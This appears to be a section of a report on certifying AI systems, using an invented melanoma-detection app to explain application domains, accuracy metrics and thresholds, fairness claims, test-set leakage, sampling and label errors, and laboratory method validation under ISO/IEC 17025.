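The domain has to specify the cameras because good results on one kind of image may not hold for another. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, warns that systems that match dermatologists on curated dermoscope images often do worse on smartphone images or in primary care. The US Food and Drug Administration's order *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), which covers software that helps trained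 physicians assess suspicious lesions, requires manufacturers to describe the compatible hardware and test the software with it.

A list of conditions needs to state how common each kind of case is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94 percent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 percent. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results if they had known the proportions.

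Wiesbrock proposes writing the domain as a probability model. For an automatic train, the modeller lists features such as weather, track and signals, estimates how often each variant occurs, and describes how the features depend on one another. An algorithm then completes the model, and testers can draw cases from it. This is useful where real cases are rare or dangerous, such as obstacles on a railway line, but the result depends on how accurate the estimated frequencies are. Drawing from real clinic visits avoids those estimates but has other practical problems.

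### Choosing what to count

In the AI Act, "accuracy" means how well a system performs its task, and providers must choose metrics for it and justify them in the technical documentation. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, divide this work into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them against each other, measuring them, and setting thresholds. They use melanoma detection as their example and argue that each choice involves value judgements as well as technical ones.

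The usual metrics for a yes-or-no classifier are calculated from four counts. True positives (TP) are melanomas the app flags, and false negatives (FN) are melanomas it misses. True negatives (TN) are harmless lesions it clears, and false positives (FP) are harmless lesions it flags.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | Share of all lesions that the app classifies correctly |
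| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of melanomas that it flags |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of harmless lesions that it clears |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged lesions that are melanoma |

If 200 of 10,000 lesions from the clinics are melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 9,800 times, so its accuracy is 98 percent. An app with 95 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity finds 190 of the melanomas and clears 8,820 of the 9,800 harmless lesions, so its accuracy is only 90.1 percent. The useless program scores higher because missed melanomas and false alarms count equally against accuracy, and harmless lesions are far more common.

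Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a real app that claimed "99.8% accuracy". The headline of the news report they cite added "in ruling out cancer", so the figure may be the share of lesions cleared by the app that are harmless. Almost any system scores high on that metric when the disease is rare. The invented app would score 99.9 percent, and the program that never finds a melanoma would score 98 percent.

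Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of lesions that are melanoma. If *p* is the prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

positive predictive value = *Se* × *p* / [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)].

At 2 percent prevalence the app flags 190 melanomas and 980 harmless lesions, so its positive predictive value is 190 / 1,170, or about 16 percent. At a specialist clinic with 20 percent prevalence, 10,000 lesions would give 1,900 correct flags and 800 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of about 70 percent. A family doctor who relied on the clinic's figure would expect about three in ten alarms to be false, when in fact about five in six would be.

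This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, which is seldom exactly true. Specialists see more harmless lesions that look like cancer, which are harder to identify as harmless. Earnshaw and colleagues found a specificity of only 21 percent for DERM, but they calculated it on lesions that dermatologists had considered suspicious enough to biopsy, so it is a poor guide to how DERM handles ordinary moles.

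For the melanoma app, sensitivity is the natural main metric, since a missed melanoma is the most dangerous error. But it cannot be the only metric, because an app that flagged 95 percent of lesions at random would also have a sensitivity of 95 percent.

### Weighing missed cancers against false alarms

Developers often combine several metrics into one score, and the formula determines how much each kind of error counts. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Balanced accuracy is the arithmetic mean of sensitivity and specificity. The table compares the two scores for three invented systems, again on 10,000 lesions with 200 melanomas.

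| System (invented) | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no melanoma" | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| App A: sensitivity 95%, specificity 90% | 10 | 980 | 90.1% | 0.28 | 92.5% |
| App B: sensitivity 60%, specificity 99% | 80 | 98 | 98.2% | 0.57 | 79.5% |

F1 ranks app B well above app A, although B misses eight times as many melanomas. Balanced accuracy reverses the order. Another version of the F score has an adjustable weight, β, that favours sensitivity. It still ranks app B higher when β is 2, but ranks app A higher when β is 3. Few doctors could tell from the weight alone which app it would favour. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same criticism of such scores and consider it more transparent to report the metrics separately. The developer must then set a minimum for each metric, which is still a value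 judgement but is easier to see.

The same conflict arises within a single app when its developer chooses the cut-off, the risk score above which the app flags a lesion. If lowering app A's cut-off raised its sensitivity to 98 percent and reduced its specificity to 75 percent, the app would find 6 more melanomas among the 10,000 lesions but raise 1,470 more false alarms, or 245 for each extra melanoma. Statistics cannot settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile. A developer could weight the two types of error, but this assumes that a patient's death and a health service's workload can be measured on one scale, which some ethicists dispute.

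ISO/IEC (2024), in a technical specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems, advises developers to set the cut-off together with "the business users". For a medical app, that phrase could easily leave out patients. In *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, an interview study on detecting skin cancer in primary care, all groups of participants found the cut-off difficult to set. Several suggested a middle band of lesions for further assessment. The claim would then have to state whether a melanoma in that band counts as found.

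The cut-off has to be set before the test, because changing it creates a different classifier. The FDA lists a modified cut-off among the changes that would probably require a new submission from the manufacturer.

Measuring is the most technical of the four choices. Once the domain is fixed, statistical theory largely determines how to estimate sensitivity, but the tester still decides which groups will have enough cases for a reliable estimate of their own. Developers often balance a test set by sex and by ethnicity separately, which can leave too few Black women to show how well the system works for them. The other three choices, selecting metrics, balancing them and deciding how good the result must be, depend more on value judgements.

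### Justifying the minimum

The cut-off applies to a single lesion, whereas the acceptance threshold is the lowest performance at which the app as a whole passes. A provider can justify this threshold by the harm people are prepared to tolerate, by human performance, or by the requirements for existing devices.

Nessler and colleagues want to derive minimum performance from the harm that can be tolerated. They argue that risk managers in conventional engineering treat the likelihood of a failure as a given, whereas with machine learning the likelihood of a wrong answer is something to set a target for. Suppose that doctors and patients' representatives agree that the app may wrongly clear at most 10 melanomas among 10,000 lesions. If *m* is the tolerable number of misses, *N* the number of lesions and *p* the prevalence of melanoma, the minimum sensitivity is 1 − *m* / (*N* × *p*). At a prevalence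 of 2 percent, this gives 1 − 10/200, or 95 percent. At 4 percent, the same tolerance would require a sensitivity of 97.5 percent.

Under the AI Act, the provider chooses the 10 in the formula. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs before engineers test against them. They point to aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. Their approach would prevent anyone from quietly adjusting the standard to fit the result, but it would also require authorities to make many decisions that legislators have so far avoided.

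Human performance looks like a more neutral yardstick, but the published figures vary widely:

- 72 percent sensitivity for dermatologists in a comparison with MelaFind, an imaging device that the FDA approved in 2011, according to Innolitics, which runs a database of FDA records.
- 83 percent for primary care physicians in the main trial of DermaSensor, a device for doctors who are not dermatologists, as *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* reports.
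- 88.5 percent for the dermatologists in Earnshaw and colleagues' study.
- 96 percent, at a specificity of 80 percent, for in-person examination with a dermoscope, a figure from systematic reviews that *Advancing skin cancer detection through deep learning and fusion of patient metadata* uses as its benchmark.

These figures cover different cancers, patients and definitions of a correct answer. The 88.5 percent counts only the first diagnosis on the dermatologist's biopsy request. The dermatologists had sent all of those lesions for biopsy or removal, including the cancers that their first diagnosis missed. A provider that wanted a low threshold could choose the 72 percent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest starting from the system's role. An app that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should perform better than dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor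 might be acceptable at a lower level.

Regulators have already accepted performance figures for existing devices. MelaFind, for example, had to reach a sensitivity of 95 percent. For lesions likely to spread, the FDA order requires a sensitivity of at least 90 percent or a clinical reason for accepting less. It sets no figure for specificity but requires a clinical justification of whatever the manufacturer reports. Physicians who use the device must also be more accurate than those who don't, so this claim covers the doctor and the software together.

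A threshold based on a precedent can share the precedent's weaknesses. In the comparison with dermatologists, MelaFind flagged 91 percent of the lesions it should have cleared (a specificity of 9 percent). The FDA's 90 percent also applies to devices that assist a trained physician who has already found a suspicious lesion. The order excludes triage, and the agency's advisory panel thought that devices working on their own should meet higher thresholds. The melanoma app helps decide which patients see a specialist, so a minimum above 90 percent is reasonable.

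All three approaches are compatible with a minimum sensitivity of 95 percent for the app. This figure follows from the agreed limit on harm, exceeds the figure for primary care physicians and matches the requirement for MelaFind. The full claim is that the app, in a named version with a fixed cut-off, flags at least 95 percent of the melanomas in its application domain. The app must also reach at least 90 percent specificity, so that it cannot pass by flagging nearly everyone.

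The third element, the statistical test, checks this claim on independent random cases. Since the claim concerns the whole domain, finding 95 percent of the melanomas in a sample does not prove it. MelaFind's criterion included a confidence level of 95 percent. The observed sensitivity was 98.3 percent, but its lower confidence bound was 95.1 percent, so MelaFind passed only narrowly.

### Separate claims for robustness and fairness

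Meeting the 95 percent minimum would not make the app "robust", a word that has several meanings. ISO/IEC recommends measuring robustness under normal operating conditions, within a domain bounded by clearly defined attributes, and also considering rare and abnormal events. Nessler and colleagues note that others use the term for performance outside the application domain. The slightly blurred photographs that clinic staff take every day belong to the app's domain, so its sensitivity covers them. Any further robustness claim must name the disturbance, its maximum size and the acceptable effect. For example, the maker could claim that changing a photograph's brightness by up to 20 percent alters the app's answer in at most 1 percent of cases (invented figures).

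Levy and Perl propose a tool, RoMA, for claims of this kind. It creates many random variations of one input, up to a stated size, and records the system's confidence in the strongest wrong answer for each. It uses the spread of these values to estimate how often a random variation would cause an error. An extended version, gRoMA, draws random inputs from a category and averages the results. RoMA's estimates differed from the true values by less than 1 percent on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where an exact calculation is possible.

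Because the variations are random, such a result does not measure how well the app withstands an attacker who searches for the most harmful change. gRoMA also examines only inputs that the system originally classified correctly. An app that missed half of all melanomas could still get an excellent score on the other half, so a robustness claim can only supplement the claim about sensitivity.

A fairness claim needs named groups, a metric and a limit. The FDA order requires separate analyses by age, body site and skin phototype, but it does not set a minimum for each group. Phototype is usually graded on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I, which always burns in the sun, to type VI, which never burns. The maker of the melanoma app could promise a sensitivity of at least 90 percent in each of three phototype groups (I and II, III and IV, and V and VI). That limit would allow the app to miss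 10 percent of the melanomas in one group even if it missed only 5 percent overall, a difference that would need to be justified.

The choice of metric is just as contentious. Suppose melanoma is ten times rarer among the clinics' patients with types V and VI, at 0.2 percent of lesions, and the app has the same sensitivity and specificity for them as for everyone else. Its positive predictive value for this group would be about 2 percent instead of 16, so the app would treat the groups equally by sensitivity and specificity but very unequally by predictive value. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a more general result. When a condition is more common in one group, a risk score usually cannot meet three criteria at once: a given score means the same probability in both groups, people with the condition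 have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. The paper concludes that meeting one fairness metric never justifies calling a system fair without qualification.

Some groups are also hard to test. In Earnshaw and colleagues' study, only 4 of the 1,230 lesions belonged to patients recorded as African. Unless the FDA decides that the earlier data are sufficient, it requires manufacturers to collect more data after release, partly for patients in whom skin cancer is rarer. The label must also name any groups for which the manufacturer has not validated the device. This warning keeps the claim accurate, but those patients still have no evidence that the device works for them.

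### The validity case

When a doctor sends a patient home because the app did not flag a mole, the doctor relies on the app's sensitivity and also assumes that an unflagged mole needs no follow-up. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a "validity case", a reasoned account of the evidence for every claim on which a consequential decision depends, including claims that the interface or the staff's habits only suggest.

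The institution has to define the claim and show that its data measure what the claim is about. It then names whatever could undermine the inference, such as missing information, and explains why the evidence applies to these people in this setting. Finally, it states which uses the evidence justifies, who must answer a challenge, and which changes call for a new assessment. An assessor reaches one of four findings:

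- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too thin, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or hold off.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

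The melanoma app would do fairly well, because a biopsy gives "melanoma" a clear medical meaning. A successful test in the clinics would support referrals by family doctors, but not a version for patients to use at home. Mukundan and colleagues give a harder example, in which an employer uses software that predicts whether applicants will stay for a year, and managers read a low score as a lack of diligence. Better predictions of who leaves would not justify that reading, since people also leave because of bad working conditions. The software's record also covers only people the employer hired, so it may not hold for all applicants.

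Mukundan and colleagues insist that "no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity", and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also reject uniform thresholds for the AI Act. They are right that no single number suits all high-risk systems. Even within melanoma detection, a sensitivity of 95 percent means 10 missed cancers per 10,000 lesions at one clinic and 100 at another where melanoma is ten times as common. But this objection does not apply to the proposal by Nessler and colleagues, who ask for a threshold for each application. The FDA order shows that a regulator can go further and set a minimum for a whole type of device, provided that it defines the type narrowly. In response to many comments that no single set of targets would suit every device, the agency allowed manufacturers to justify a lower sensitivity.

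If a validity case has no number fixed beforehand, an assessor who already knows the result can find reasons why it is good enough. Mukundan and colleagues therefore want the standard of evidence set before testing "where feasible". They acknowledge that nobody has yet tried out their proposal, so it is unknown whether two assessors would reach the same finding on the same case.

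## Choosing test cases and establishing the right answers

To test whether the melanoma app flags at least 95 percent of the melanomas in its application domain, a tester needs lesions from that domain and a reliable diagnosis for each. Public collections provide skin photographs with diagnoses at almost no cost, but their owners gathered them in particular hospitals for other purposes, and developers have often trained their systems on them.

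A random draw from the domain avoids both problems. If every lesion the clinics photograph has the same chance of selection, hard and easy cases appear in the sample about as often as in practice, even if nobody knows what makes a case hard. The sample must also be independent of development, because developers can fit a system to any case they know about. Nessler and colleagues therefore want the tester to draw the cases only after training ends. For the app, that could mean using lesions photographed after the maker froze the version under test.

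### What happens at a new site

Test results from one collection can be a poor guide to results on another. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on a new component for neural networks, reports results for a skin model on two collections. The researchers trained the model on HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 dermoscope images, and tested it by cross-validation, which means training on most of the collection and testing on the rest, in rotation. They then ran the model, unchanged, on a collection from Barcelona. Accuracy fell from 81.7 to 65.2 percent, and sensitivity for melanoma fell from 45.2 to 18.6 percent. The model was already weak on the first collection, so the size of the drop may not apply to a finished product.

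In *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) tested a device that doctors can already buy. At two Australian skin cancer practices, doctors photographed 373 suspicious lesions and then removed them for biopsy. Pathologists found melanoma in 114. The device had flagged 72 of these, a sensitivity of 63.2 percent, and its specificity was 53.7 percent. Studies of the same device in Europe and America had reported sensitivities of 81.6 to 97.1 percent and specificities of 78.8 to 88.9 percent.

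The choice of cases may explain part of this gap. Like Earnshaw and colleagues' figure for DERM, the Australian specificity was measured only on lesions that doctors already considered suspicious. Three-quarters of the melanomas were confined to the outermost layer of the skin, and none had grown deeper than one millimetre. The results apply to early melanomas and the moles that resemble them, not to everything a family doctor photographs.

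The drop varies widely in other fields. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, found lower performance outside the development data in all of them. In one, accuracy fell from 92.3 to 91.1 percent. In another, specificity fell from 94 to 70 percent when the researchers moved to older accident patients, while sensitivity barely changed. A tester therefore cannot correct a developer's figure by subtracting a standard amount, and has to measure performance in the domain itself.

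### How test cases leak into development

Leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the system before the test. It often happens by accident when a dataset contains several images of the same patient. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) found this fault in DermaMNIST, a popular research dataset made from HAM10000. The 10,015 images in HAM10000 show only 7,470 different lesions, because clinics photographed many lesions from several angles or at several magnifications. The makers of DermaMNIST split the images at random rather than by lesion, so 641 lesions appeared in both the training and the test data. A model can get such cases right by recognising the lesion rather than the disease.

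Abhishek and colleagues moved all the images of these lesions into the training data. The accuracy of one standard network then rose from about 74 to 83 percent, although one would expect it to fall. The correction had also enlarged the training data and changed the mix of test cases, so we cannot tell from the two figures how much the leak had raised accuracy. The same type of network reached only 68 percent on 1,511 separate images from a 2018 competition.

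The usual remedy is to keep all of a patient's images together when splitting the data. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) grouped images by patient where the data allowed it, and otherwise by lesion, before splitting them. Grouping by patient is safer because two moles on one person share the same skin and were usually photographed with the same camera. However, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that it makes the test data harder to balance by features of individual images. Identity numbers can also be wrong. Abhishek and colleagues used software to search HAM10000 for similar images and found 18 pairs that were recorded as different lesions but showed the same one. A notified body with access to the training data could search it in a similar way for matches to its own test cases.

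Test cases also leak into development through repeated use. The paper that introduced Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs of skin diseases, used the same images to decide when to stop training and to report the final result. Suppose the app's maker tries 20 versions on the same 200 melanomas and each has a true sensitivity of 93 percent (invented figures). If their errors are independent, each version has about a one-in-six chance of scoring 95 percent or more by luck, and the chance that at least one does so is 97 percent. In practice, versions of the same app tend to miss the same melanomas, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

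Developers can cause leakage without training on the test data. An engineer who sees the app miss pale melanomas in a test will naturally look for more pale melanomas to train on. This is good engineering, but the old test then overstates how well the app handles problems nobody has noticed yet. Language models have a similar problem on a larger scale, because their training data can include published test questions.

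### Finding enough melanomas

If 2 percent of lesions are melanomas, a tester who wants 1,000 melanomas must draw about 50,000 lesions at random and establish a diagnosis for each. Drawing the two groups separately, for example 1,000 melanomas and 2,000 other lesions, takes far less work.

Sensitivity and specificity need no correction under this design, since each depends on only one of the two groups. Any figure that mixes the groups does. If the app flags 950 of the melanomas and 200 of the other lesions, 83 percent of the flagged lesions are melanoma, but only because the tester put so many melanomas into the sample. To correct this, the tester gives each lesion a weight:

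weight = the group's share of the domain / the group's share of the sample.

Each melanoma gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.333, or 0.06, and each other lesion gets 0.98 / 0.667, or 1.47. The weighted counts are 57 correct flags and 294 false alarms, so the positive predictive value is 57 / 351, or about 16 percent, the same as in a simple random sample.

This calculation assumes that the tester knows the prevalence. If it were really 1 percent, the positive predictive value would be about 9 percent. The melanomas and the harmless moles must also come from the same clinics, cameras and period. If the melanomas came from a hospital archive and the harmless moles from family doctors, the app could score well by telling the cameras apart.

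The 1,000 melanomas must also be a random sample of all the melanomas in the domain. This condition is harder to meet, because the tester can only draw melanomas that somebody has diagnosed. Suppose 10,000 lesions include 200 melanomas, and doctors recognised and biopsied 180 of them, while the other 20 looked harmless. If the app finds 175 of the 180 but only 10 of the 20, its true sensitivity is 185 / 200, or 92.5 percent. A test on the diagnosed melanomas alone would give 97 percent, so the app would pass.

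The solution is to divide the lesions by something known from the start, such as whether the doctor ordered a biopsy. The tester takes many lesions from the biopsied group and a smaller random sample from the rest, establishes the diagnosis of each sampled lesion, and then applies the weights. Nessler and colleagues accept such oversampling of critical cases if the tester adapts the performance measures and can justify the design mathematically.

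Separate draws help little with small groups of patients because there are few cases to draw from. The clinics photograph 200,000 lesions a year. In the table, 5 percent of all lesions are on skin types V and VI, and 0.2 percent of those are melanoma, which amounts to about 20 melanomas a year.

| Design (invented figures) | Lesions in the test | Melanomas | Melanomas, types V and VI | Other lesions, types V and VI |
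|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 50,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 2,495 |
| Melanomas and others drawn separately | 3,000 | 1,000 | 5 | about 100 |
| The same, plus every type V and VI melanoma of the year | 3,015 | 1,015 | 20 | about 100 |

The cheaper design loses most of the evidence on false alarms in this group and adds no melanomas. The clinics found only 20 melanomas in these patients, so even if the tester includes them all, there would be only about 10 for each sex. To get more, the tester would have to wait several years or go to other clinics, whose patients may differ.

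### When synthetic cases are acceptable

Image-generating software could produce as many images of melanomas on dark skin as the tester wants. Nessler and colleagues accept synthetic cases for part of a test, provided that there is a precise mathematical argument for the application in question. For the app, the argument could be that synthetic melanomas carry a tenth of the weight in the overall sensitivity, and that earlier trials have shown the app's sensitivity on them to be within 5 percentage points of its sensitivity on real ones. The synthetic cases can then shift the overall result by at most half a percentage point.

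The difficult part is establishing the 5 points. The tester has to run the app on real and synthetic lesions of the same kind and compare the error rates. The app may react to traces of the generating software that people cannot see, so it is not enough for dermatologists to find the images realistic. The tester also has to show that the reference answers are right, since a generated melanoma has no tissue to biopsy. If the app's maker trained on images from the same generator, the test cases have leaked.

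These checks need real cases, so they are weakest where real cases are scarce and synthetic ones would be most useful. With 20 real melanomas from patients with skin types V and VI, a tester could detect only a large difference between real and generated images. Altered photographs are easier to justify when the claim is about the effect of the alteration, such as a 20 percent change in brightness.

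### Fresh cases or a common test set

Nessler and colleagues call the idea of a fixed test set for certification a fallacy. An authority might, for example, test every melanoma app in Europe on the same 3,000 carefully diagnosed lesions. But a company may use any trick to improve its product, including adding hand-picked cases to the training data. Once sales depend on a fixed set, nobody can rule out that information about it has influenced training. Nessler and colleagues do not object to fixed sets in research, where scientists compare training methods under equal conditions.

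Kuch and Kirmes want results to be comparable across borders and think it may be necessary to develop objective test and reference datasets, possibly synthetic ones. They mention the ISO standard for producers of reference materials as a possible basis.

Laboratories use NIST's reference paint to check their own measurements before testing actual toys. The paint's lead content is public, which does no harm because a toymaker gains nothing from knowing it. Laboratories could use a public reference dataset for AI in the same way, by running the same frozen model on it and checking whether they get the same score. But a developer can train a model on the dataset, which could make its score unreliable for deciding whether a product passes.

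Nessler and colleagues are therefore right to reject public test sets for pass-or-fail decisions. Results can still be comparable without a public set if every tester draws fresh cases from the same domain by the same procedure, although chance will add some variation between samples. The main drawback is the cost of new diagnoses for each round of testing.

### NIST's closed tests

As a compromise, the tester can keep a fixed test set secret, or sequestered, and run the systems on it. NIST launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), a data provider gives NIST a task and a dataset that others cannot access. A model provider submits a model, which NIST tests on the hidden data. Participation is voluntary, and NIST publishes each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty. NIST protects the data and models as controlled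 unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

AITE began with the three tests that NIST's *AITE Overview* describes. In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* contained scores for only one unnamed example model.

| Test | Cases | Task | Score (95% interval); lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices) | 641 | Estimate from a measurement image whether there are two dots, one or none | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
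| Human genome | 10,000 | Decide whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | 3,000 | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The genome score is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the example model did slightly worse than chance. NIST chose the cases from difficult regions of the genome because most of the sequence contains no variants. That choice makes sense for comparing models, but the score does not estimate how often a model would be wrong across a whole genome.

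For the public safety test, annotators labelled scripted videos. NIST weights the errors as if emergencies made up 1 percent of cases, whatever their share in the test. It also treats a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss, which is surprising for a system meant to detect emergencies. The score is therefore the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate. One false alarm in 3,000 cases would add at least 0.66, so the example model could have scored 0.069 only if it raised no false alarms or if NIST used other weights.

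A closed test prevents developers from training on the cases, but they still learn something from every score. If a company can submit 20 versions, it can pick one that scored highest by luck, so the tester has to limit attempts or replace cases. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the reference answers. A hidden dataset is no more representative of an application domain than a public one unless somebody drew it at random. NIST warns on its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* web page that results on the programme's few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data. The most useful part of AITE for a notified body is its procedure for handling data and models, which the body could copy using a sample from the product's own domain.

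### Establishing the right diagnosis

The reference answer for melanoma usually comes from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the removed tissue under a microscope. A biopsy is better evidence than a photograph, but it can still be wrong. *From Slide to Insight*, a review of AI in melanoma pathology, reports a diagnostic accuracy of 72 to 82 percent for invasive melanoma in studies that used consensus panels.

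Doctors cannot cut out thousands of harmless moles just to test an app. For lesions that are not biopsied, the tester can rely on a panel of experts or on follow-up, where a doctor checks months later whether the lesion has changed. The HAM10000 dataset mixes biopsies, follow-up, expert consensus and a form of microscopy on living skin. A test report should give the number of cases confirmed by each method, because the method can influence the result. If experts use only photographs to confirm that moles are harmless, doubtful moles tend to drop out of the test set, and the app's specificity looks better than it is.

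In a typical adjudication procedure, two experts diagnose each case independently, and a third decides where they disagree. None of them should see the app's answer, because it could influence their judgment. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a language model disagreed with trained annotators on difficult images, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer in about half of the cases. The model was often right, but a reference answer influenced by the system under test is no longer independent of it.

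To judge whether experts agree well enough, testers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected if both experts had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. When Abhishek and colleagues had two people check 1,425 pairs of photographs for duplicates, the two agreed on 99.58 percent. But nearly all the pairs were duplicates, so chance alone would have produced about 97 percent agreement, and kappa was 0.87.

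Correcting for chance agreement matters even more for rare diseases. In an invented example, two dermatologists each diagnose melanoma in 2 percent of lesions and agree on 97 percent of all lesions, yet each confirms only a quarter of the other's melanoma diagnoses. Chance alone would produce 96.08 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.23.

### What wrong labels do to the result

Suppose the app has a true sensitivity of 97 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, but 4 percent of the "melanoma" labels are wrong. Of 1,000 lesions with that label, 960 are melanomas, and the app flags 931 of them. The other 40 are harmless, and it flags 4. The tester therefore counts 935 correct flags and reports a sensitivity of 93.5 percent, so an app that meets the 95 percent requirement fails. If *e* is the share of wrong labels, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

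measured sensitivity = (1 − *e*) × *Se* + *e* × (1 − *Sp*).

A perfect app would score only 96 percent on this test. To score 95 percent, an app with the same specificity would need a true sensitivity of about 98.5 percent.

The formula assumes that the app treats the 40 mislabelled lesions like other harmless ones. They probably look more like melanoma than most harmless lesions do, which may be why somebody labelled them wrongly. If the app flagged half of them, the measured sensitivity would be 95.1 percent and the app would pass. The rate of wrong labels is therefore not enough to correct the result.

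An error rate of 4 percent is realistic. Two dermatologists checked 504 images from Fitzpatrick17k and judged 3.4 percent to have the wrong diagnosis. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the best-known test set for image recognition, and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. Researchers commonly use these validation images as test data. A third of the images showed objects from several categories but had only one label. The annotators also had to keep revising their instructions, for example on whether a toy gun counts as a gun, so some of the errors came from unclear definitions rather than carelessness.

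*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one. According to the new labels, 11.1 percent of the original labels were wrong, while the earlier relabelling put the figure at 15.7 percent. The two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 percent of images. Guo then collected the images that all 66 image classifiers tested got wrong. For 1,833 of these, the new labels clearly showed whether the original label was right, and it was wrong for 61 percent. Only 11 percent of the 1,833 were correctly labelled and showed a single object, as images in a hard test should.

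Testers who want more difficult cases should therefore select them by features such as lesion size or hair cover, not by whether existing systems fail on them. In the melanoma example, too, the app seems to miss 65 melanomas, but 36 of these are harmless lesions with the wrong label. Before failing the app, the tester should send the apparent misses back to the pathologists. The tester should mix in lesions that the app flagged, so that the pathologists cannot tell which diagnoses would help it pass.

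## Checking the test method itself

A test can produce a wrong score even if its cases are well chosen and its diagnoses are reliable. To test the melanoma app, the laboratory also has to convert the photographs into files the app accepts, install the right version, collect thousands of answers and count them. A fault in any of these steps could move the measured sensitivity from 94 to 96 percent and turn a fail into a pass. Laboratories therefore have to test their methods too, and ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), known as ISO/IEC 17025, sets the requirements. It applies to any organisation that carries out tests, whatever its size. ISO/IEC confirmed the standard in February 2026.

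### Verifying a standard method or validating a new one

*Requirements in Section 7.2 “Selection, Verification and Validation of Methods”* (Kramer, 2023), a set of slides for an accreditation body, explains that if the customer does not specify a method, the laboratory must choose a suitable one and tell the customer which it is. For a standard method, the laboratory only needs to verify that it can achieve the method's documented performance. It must validate methods it has developed itself, as well as standard methods that it modifies or uses outside their intended scope.

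ISO/IEC's example of a new use is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human blood serum. Similarly, a test designed for specialists' dermoscope images would need validation before anyone used it for family doctors' photographs.

Almost every test of an AI system currently needs validation. European Accreditation's *40.5 Question on Validation / Verification of methods* describes a standard method as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus. The document should be public and state how well the method performs. A typical AI benchmark (a published set of tasks with scoring rules) lacks that approval and those performance figures. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for Method Verification and Validation in Testing Laboratories* (2021) requires validation for methods from the scientific literature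 even if the publication includes performance data. If a laboratory only changes the equipment or staff for a validated method, verification is enough.

How much validation a method needs depends on how it will be used. ISO/IEC 17025 lists techniques such as measuring reference materials, deliberately varying the conditions, and comparing results with those from another validated method or other laboratories. Validation can also cover how the laboratory obtains and handles its samples. Eurachem's *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (2025) added this subject in its third edition. For the melanoma app, handling includes everything that happens to a photograph between the clinic's phone and the app.

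The laboratory must keep the validation procedure, the requirements, the results and a statement of whether the method suits its intended use. According to *7.5 Technical Records*, an unofficial reproduction of clause 7.5, its records of each later test must allow someone to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. For an AI system, this means recording the exact model version, the cut-off, the software versions, the scoring script and a digital fingerprint of every test file. The laboratory should also keep the system's raw answers. If a supplier withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, nobody can rerun the test, but another laboratory can still use those answers to check the scoring.

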